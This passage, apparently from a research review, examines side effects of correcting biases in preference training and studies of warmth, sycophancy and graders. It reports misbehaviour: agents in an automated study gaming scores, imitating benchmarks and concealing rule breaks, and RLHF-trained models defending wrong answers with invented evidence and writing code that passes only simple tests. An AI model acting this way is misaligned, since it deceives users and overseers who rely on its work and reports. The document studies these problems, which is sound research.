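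Removing the length direction worked better overall but produced the largest loss in the table. It almost eliminated the Allen Institute model's preference for short answers, yet the selected responses got worse. So even a length test within prompts doesn't reliably predict the effect on quality. The re-tests did not measure confidence or sycophancy, so we can't use them to distinguish substitution from overcorrection. Lamparth and colleagues ran calibration at only one strength, although Huang and colleagues allow users to adjust it.

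### Missing evidence in 30 published works

Lamparth and colleagues then surveyed 30 works on correcting biases in preference training. None reports the evidence needed to establish success without side effects.

Quality fell in at least one setting in five works, counting losses found in the re-tests. Another twelve, including those on ODIN, cross-prompt pairing and Crome, report better responses from the trained or selected policy but don't track a stated list of other undesired properties. The remaining thirteen don't isolate how the correction affects the quality of the policy's responses. A few works measured length or refusals in those responses, but none measured confidence, which a length penalty is especially likely to affect.

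Missing evidence doesn't mean the methods failed, and some of the classifications are debatable. In one summarisation setting, Park and colleagues found that adding the length penalty to DPO lowered the win rate from about 56% to about 45%. They called the change statistically insignificant, while Lamparth and colleagues estimate that it is significant. Each figure comes from one training run and a GPT-4 judge that may favour longer answers, so the drop may not reflect worse summaries.

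### A testing procedure

A developer should choose the quality measures and the list of undesired properties before seeing any results, then train two policies from the same reference policy with the same settings, one on the original reward and one on the corrected reward. Short training runs are enough for a first test. Best-of-N takes even less computation, but it depends only on how the reward ranks responses, so it can miss a change in the size of the score differences.

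Correcting scores for a bias often changes their spread, which has the same effect as changing β and could by itself shift the length, confidence and quality of responses. The developer can rescale the corrected scores to their original spread, or at least report the standard deviation before and after.

Lamparth and colleagues recommend repeating the comparison with at least two reference policies from different model families, since a correction that works with one may fail with another. The developer should report each result separately, because an average could hide a failure. It also helps to estimate the correction on two kinds of audit data, such as human labels and LLM labels. Corrections estimated on different data can produce different outcomes even with the same reference policy.

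For every policy, the developer measures quality and at least length, confidence and sycophancy. One quality measure isn't enough, since in the length-penalty experiment the loss on TriviaQA did not show up in MMLU scores. The grader should also be independent of the reward, because a grader that applies the same criteria can miss a loss of quality, as in Mahmoud and colleagues' study of rubrics. The developer needs to compare confidence with accuracy, because a model that is right more often should also be more confident. The developer also needs to repeat runs to estimate the noise, and the more properties they track, the more likely one is to change by chance.

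Averages can still mislead, so the developer also needs prompts where quality and the property conflict. Suppose half the users in a test are right, and a policy agrees with 90% of them and with 30% of the users who are wrong, for an overall rate of 60%. A correction that stopped all agreement with mistaken users would lower the overall rate to 45%, but so would one that cut agreement with correct users from 90% to 60% and left the other rate alone. The developer needs separate results for the two groups to tell the useful correction from the harmful one.

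The same approach works for other properties. For length, the test can combine questions that need one sentence with questions that need a detailed explanation. For confidence, it can combine questions the model usually gets right with questions it usually gets wrong.

If quality falls, the developer can repeat the test with weaker corrections, for example by subtracting a quarter, half and three quarters of the estimated length effect. If any of the resulting policies is better than the uncorrected one, the full correction was too strong. If none is better, the correction is probably removing something that contributes to quality or is correlated with it in this policy's responses, and adjusting its strength won't help.

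Lamparth and colleagues did not apply the whole procedure to any correction. Their length-penalty experiment used only one reference policy, and they did not track confidence or sycophancy in their re-tests. The procedure is well motivated, but nobody has shown how often it would change a developer's decision or how much it would cost at the scale of a commercial model.

Passing the test shows only that the bias did not move to a measured property, and a short list of properties can omit many others. According to Lamparth and colleagues, an audit by Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) tested 17 candidate properties and found 10 that the reward model used in the length-penalty experiment favoured but a strong LLM judge disfavoured. They included triple spaces between words, invented supporting details and a made-up quotation from a named official. The length-penalty experiment measured none of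 these, so any of them could have become more common.

An automated search of this kind can add properties to the list. The developer then has to measure the new properties in the trained policy's responses, because a policy doesn't necessarily learn every bias of its reward model. Correcting several properties together has the same limit, since optimisation can still shift the bias to a property that wasn't corrected.

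### Side effects in an automated study

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) reported a much larger search for corrections. AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 designed training methods to reduce ten failures, including sycophancy, deception and concealing uncertainty, in models with roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters. Each method had about 30 minutes of training on one GPU, and an evaluator tested the trained model.

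For each failure, the agents tried to improve three to five benchmarks at once. The evaluator calculated how much of the possible improvement a method achieved on each:

share closed = (new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

It then combined these shares with a geometric mean, so a method could not score well by fixing one version of a failure while leaving another untouched. A method that closed 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third would have an ordinary average of 53% but a geometric mean of zero. In a comparison run where the agents optimised only one benchmark, the improvement did not generalise.

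Chen and colleagues also used several tests that the agents did not optimise for. For all ten failures, the top method improved scores on a benchmark hidden from the agents. The researchers used those scores to choose a method for further testing, so the stronger evidence comes from Petri, a tool that simulates conversations meant to provoke misbehaviour. They did not use Petri's results to select methods in the main experiment, and the chosen methods beat the original model on almost every failure and conversation length. The improvements also carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger.

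These tests show that the targeted failure declined in new settings, but not whether something else got worse. To limit side effects, the evaluator tested general ability on MMLU, GSM8K and IFEval, a test of instruction-following. It rejected a method if the trained model's 95% confidence interval on any of them fell entirely below the original model's.

That rule catches large losses but can miss moderate ones. With 500 questions, a fall from 60% to 52% would pass because the two intervals would still overlap slightly. The choice of benchmarks can also hide losses. In the length-penalty experiment, MMLU scores stayed flat while TriviaQA accuracy fell by 15 points, so a method with a similar side effect might pass here too.

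Anthropic wrote in its summary of the study that the fixes worked "without degrading capabilities". The paper's phrase, "largely preserving general capability", better describes what the rule can establish.

The score for each failure covered only benchmarks for that failure, so a method that reduced sycophancy by making the model hide its uncertainty would have lost no points unless general ability also fell. A developer who adopted one of the sycophancy methods would also need to check that the model still agrees with users who are right.

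To guard against false successes, the researchers also monitored 1,601 agent runs and excluded the 2.4% in which they detected cheating. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance. Others built training data that imitated the benchmark, and others concealed that they had broken a rule. Even without cheating, the best method's score is somewhat inflated because it is the highest of about 150 noisy scores. This also affects the comparison with 28 human researchers. Their ideas did worse than the agents' best methods, but they had no chance to revise those ideas after seeing results.

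A further experiment came closer to testing for substitution. Agents spent a week on each of two larger models, with 32 and 72 billion parameters, trying to reduce all ten failures together. A method that moved a problem from sycophancy to deception would do worse under this joint score, and Chen and colleagues report that the agents reduced all ten. But the agents were optimising directly for the Petri audit scores, so those scores are weaker evidence than the audits in the main experiment. A method could also shift the problem to a property outside the ten.

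## Properties that are partly quality or that graders cannot see

To test a correction, a developer has to know the right level of the property and be able to measure quality. Some properties, such as warmth, have no single right level because they improve some answers and worsen others. On some tasks, graders can't tell a correct answer from one that only looks correct.

### Why removing the whole property lowers quality

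Agreement is the extreme case, because when a user states a belief and wants a yes or no, as in the knuckle and smoking examples, the answer's accuracy depends entirely on whether it agrees with the user. A reward that scores agreeing and disagreeing answers equally on every such prompt therefore can't reward accuracy on any of them.

Warmth is less closely tied to quality, but removing it can still cause a loss. Suppose warmth adds one point of quality to answers for people in distress and subtracts one from answers to technical questions. Assume also that the two kinds of prompt are equally common and that the reference policy is warm half the time on both. Training at β = 1 on a reward that reflects these values makes 73% of the answers to distressed users warm and 27% of the technical ones. Warmth then adds an average of 0.23 points per answer.

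When warmth is removed from the reward, both shares stay at 50% and the average gain is zero. Any other fixed weight does no better, because it makes the policy equally warm on both kinds of prompt. The average value of warmth across all prompts is also zero here, so a developer who looked only at that average would wrongly conclude that removing warmth was harmless.

### Warmth and factual errors

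Adding warmth can also lower accuracy. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) had GPT-4o rewrite the responses in 1,617 real ChatGPT conversations to sound warmer while keeping the meaning and facts the same. They fine-tuned five models, from an 8-billion-parameter Llama to GPT-4o, on the rewritten conversations and tested them on trivia, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medical questions.

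The warm models had higher error rates than the original models on all four tests, by 4.9 percentage points on trivia, 8.6 on medicine and 7.4 on average. The abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, which probably describes the worse conditions. The gap widened to 11.9 points when the user mentioned feeling sad and to 11 points when the user stated a wrong belief.

Several controls suggest that warmth was responsible for the higher error rates. The warm models did about as well as the originals on MMLU and GSM8K, except for the smallest, which scored 8.6 points lower on MMLU. The warm models also gave shorter answers, but after allowing for length, the average effect only fell to 7.0 points. The researchers also trained three of the larger models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style. These models' error rates ranged from 13 points lower than the originals' to 3 points higher.

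If the rewrites kept the facts, the training data contained no new errors for the models to learn. The researchers checked only a sample of 50, so some rewrites may have introduced errors. They suggest that the models had already linked warmth with going along with people, either from human conversation, where kindness often means softening the truth, or from raters who rewarded warmth over correctness. Training for warmth could then also make the models go along with people more, even when the content is matched. They propose adding examples of warm but honest disagreement, but did not test this.

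Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, dispute this explanation. They rebuilt the dataset at about ten times the size and trained three models of about 8 billion parameters on either the warm rewrites or the original responses. On three of the tests that Ibrahim and colleagues used, accuracy fell by an average of 5.9 points with the warm responses and 6.3 with the originals. Shi and colleagues conclude that the loss of accuracy comes from fine-tuning on a different kind of data, not from warmth.

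That conclusion is probably too broad. Ibrahim and colleagues' cold-style control used models with at least 32 billion parameters, and smaller models may lose accuracy after almost any fine-tuning. ChatGPT wrote the original responses and another model rewrote them, so the two sets also differ in more than tone. The two results are compatible if fine-tuning harms small models in general and warmth does additional harm in larger ones. Training models of several sizes on neutral, warm and cold rewrites would test this.

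### Defining the property relative to the prompt

A developer who wants warmth only where it helps can make the target depend on the prompt. In a second experiment, Shi and colleagues had GPT-4o answer 4,803 prompts twice, once warmly throughout and once in a tone that depended on the prompt: direct for mathematics and law, firm for prompts that invite sycophancy, professional for medicine, and warm for emotional support. The table gives scores on MASK, which tests whether a model under pressure contradicts the beliefs it otherwise states.

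| Model | Before training | Warm throughout | Tone by subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50% | 27% | 42% |
| Qwen3 8B | 31% | 22% | 51% |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 68% | 55% | 62% |

Training on uniformly warm answers lowered honesty in every model, which is evidence that warmth itself does harm. Training on answers with varied tone gave better honesty scores with the same prompts and author, although the firm answers may have differed in content as well as tone. However, the models trained on uniformly warm answers did at least as well on TruthfulQA and MedQA, and usually scored highest for empathy.

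Assigning tone by subject is also crude. A student who feels stupid after spending hours on a mathematics problem needs some kindness as well as a correct solution, but would get only the solution under a rule that classifies the message as mathematics.

Whether a response should agree with the user depends on whether the user is right, so Bhattacharjee and colleagues' grader labels the user's claim first. The labels include separate categories for religious beliefs and personal experiences, so the grader doesn't have to call these true or false. But their measure of inappropriate agreement doesn't count unwarranted challenges to valid claims, so a policy could get a perfect score by challenging every user. A developer who trains on this measure needs a second one for unwarranted disagreement.

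Many requests for advice have no right answer to check against, so Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy*, compare a model's answers with and without a stated user preference. They ask the model 30 times whether some everyday choice is good or bad, and keep the topic if at least 80% of the answers agree. They then ask again in new conversations where the user states a preference opposite to the model's usual answer. A response counts as sycophantic if it switches to the user's side. Across 17 models, the rate of sycophantic responses ranged from 5% to 56%.

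Jiang and colleagues argue that a switch in the model's opinion can only reflect sycophancy, because the user has given no new information. This is doubtful for personal choices, where what someone wants bears on what is good for them. Switches were most common on education, relationships and work, and least common on the environment. The definition also takes the model's first opinion as the standard, so a model with a bad first opinion counts as non-sycophantic if it keeps that opinion.

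The same study shows why a detector needs the prompt. The researchers told the models not to mention the user's preference, then trained classifiers to recognise switches from the response alone. Given one sycophantic and one non-sycophantic response, the best classifier ranked them correctly about 70% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing.

### Letting the user set the level

Users can also choose the level of a property themselves. This works well for length, formatting and tone, which are largely matters of taste, but poorly for agreement, because a user who asks for an agreeable assistant doesn't know which of their own beliefs are false.

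A setting can also change more than the user intended. When Shi and colleagues instructed GPT-4o-mini to be warm throughout, its accuracy on trivia fell from 73.2% to 62.0%. An instruction to be warm only about emotional content avoided this loss. With Llama 3.1 8B, the instruction to be warm throughout halved accuracy on medical reasoning but raised accuracy on school mathematics from 39.0% to 64.6%, perhaps because the longer prompt encouraged more careful reasoning. A developer would need to test each setting on each model.

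### Do users want sycophancy?

If users prefer sycophantic answers, their ratings and choice of settings will reward sycophancy. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that people trusted and preferred sycophantic advice, even though it made them surer they were in the right and less willing to repair a conflict. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, found no demand for greater sycophancy. A third study, *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), let people try three chatbots and choose one.

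The designs compare sycophancy with different things. The figures for Cheng and colleagues' live-chat experiment come from the 2025 preprint of the same title by Cheng, Lee and colleagues.

| Study | Participants | Alternative to the sycophantic chatbot | Result for the sycophantic chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues, live chat | 800, discussing a real conflict of their own | One told to treat the user's actions as unjustified | Rated 9% higher for quality and 13% higher for likelihood of reuse |
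| Conlon and Schwardmann | 1,510, making economic decisions | An ordinary chatbot, already sycophantic | Chosen again 1.5 percentage points less often |
| *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* | 500, on topics they chose | A neutral one and a challenging one | Chosen by 54.6% |

The first two results are compatible. Cheng and colleagues show that people prefer support to condemnation, but not whether they prefer support to a fair assessment. Conlon and Schwardmann started from a chatbot whose arguments already favoured the user's side 62% of the time, and raised this to 77%. Participants found the more sycophantic version slightly less useful and less enjoyable. People may like moderate validation but dislike anything beyond that, in which case current chatbots could already be close to the level people like best.

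The situations also differ, since someone describing a quarrel may want comfort, while someone dividing money between savings and shares has more reason to want information. The ordinary chatbot gave Conlon and Schwardmann's participants useful information, which improved their accuracy on tasks with a correct answer. It also moved people who leaned in opposite directions 0.22 standard deviations closer together. With the more sycophantic version, this convergence almost disappeared.

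Developers also need to know whether users would accept less sycophancy than they get now. The three-chatbot study provides the closest evidence because it included a neutral option, and most participants still chose the sycophantic chatbot. They tended to say that it understood them best or was easiest to talk to, not that it gave the most useful advice. Those reasons suggest that a less sycophantic assistant could keep some of the sycophantic chatbot's appeal by showing that it has understood the user, though the study did not test such an assistant.

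None of these studies can determine how much validation counts as quality. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge in *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, a reply to a published critique, that the right amount depends on whether the AI is acting as an adviser, an editor or an assistant, and that users often expect several of these roles at once. A developer therefore has to decide which role to train for before using approval as a label.

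Approval is also a poor guide because users may not notice sycophancy. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, participants described the sycophantic chatbot as objective or fair about as often as they did the other one.

### Errors that graders can't see

The problem is more serious when training teaches a model to hide its mistakes from graders. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated this with two 7-billion-parameter models. The first answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and the researchers trained it with reward models fitted to human judgements. The second wrote programs, and they rewarded it when a program passed its two simplest tests, because their graders mostly wrote simple tests themselves.

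People then judged answers from before and after training, with three minutes for each question and ten for each program. Their approval rose by 6.0 or 9.4 percentage points on the questions, depending on the reward model, and by 14.3 points on the programs, but correctness barely changed. With one of the reward models, the share of wrong answers to the questions that people accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1%. The share of incorrect programs they accepted rose by 18.3 points.

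One trained model defended wrong answers with selective or invented evidence, and the other wrote programs that were harder to read but still passed simple tests. Nobody had instructed either model to deceive. A probe that almost perfectly detected flaws deliberately planted in another model did no better than chance on these errors. The models are old and the graders were short of time, so the size of the effect may not carry over to current systems. The same incentive exists wherever graders approve answers they can't fully check.

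### Why relabelling can't recover the difference

Let a stand for everything about a response that affects the graders' judgement, and let c be 1 if the response is correct and 0 if it isn't. If no grader can detect correctness beyond what a reveals, then

P(label | a, c) = P(label | a)

Suppose a correct and an incorrect answer look equally convincing, and 70% of graders approve of each. Adding more graders makes both estimates more precise, but both still approach 70%. Subtracting a length effect, reweighting the graders or training a new reward model on their labels can't separate the answers either, because these methods all rely on labels that are unrelated to correctness when answers look equally convincing.

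This differs from ordinary bias or noise, where the labels still contain the difference between correct and incorrect answers and a developer can recover it by collecting more of them. If 75% of graders approved of the correct answer and 65% of the incorrect one, and 100 graders judged each, the correct answer would get more approvals about 93% of the time.

Equally convincing answers get the same reward, so under the exact solution for the optimised policy, training multiplies their probabilities by the same factor. If 60% of the reference policy's answers at a given level of convincingness are correct, the same share of the trained policy's answers at that level will be correct, at any β. Overall accuracy can improve only if more convincing answers are also more often correct.

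Graders need new information to recover the difference, such as a hidden test, a reference answer or more time. Wen and colleagues called for research on assisting graders, and later experiments with LLM judges, described above, had mixed results. A marking scheme helped in the exam study, reference answers both helped and misled judges in *Curse of Knowledge*, and Mahmoud and colleagues' model lost factual correctness even with a more accurate judge.

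These experiments don't show whether assistance would protect human graders from a policy trained on their assisted judgements. To find out, researchers could train one policy on assisted labels and another on unassisted ones, then measure how often assisted graders accept new wrong answers from each. The reference policy's answers alone would be too easy a test, because training favours errors that the assistance misses.

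The researchers would also need correct answers from a source other than the graders, such as hidden unit tests or experts with unlimited time. No such source exists for advice about a family quarrel, so the developer has to decide whose judgement of quality to use.
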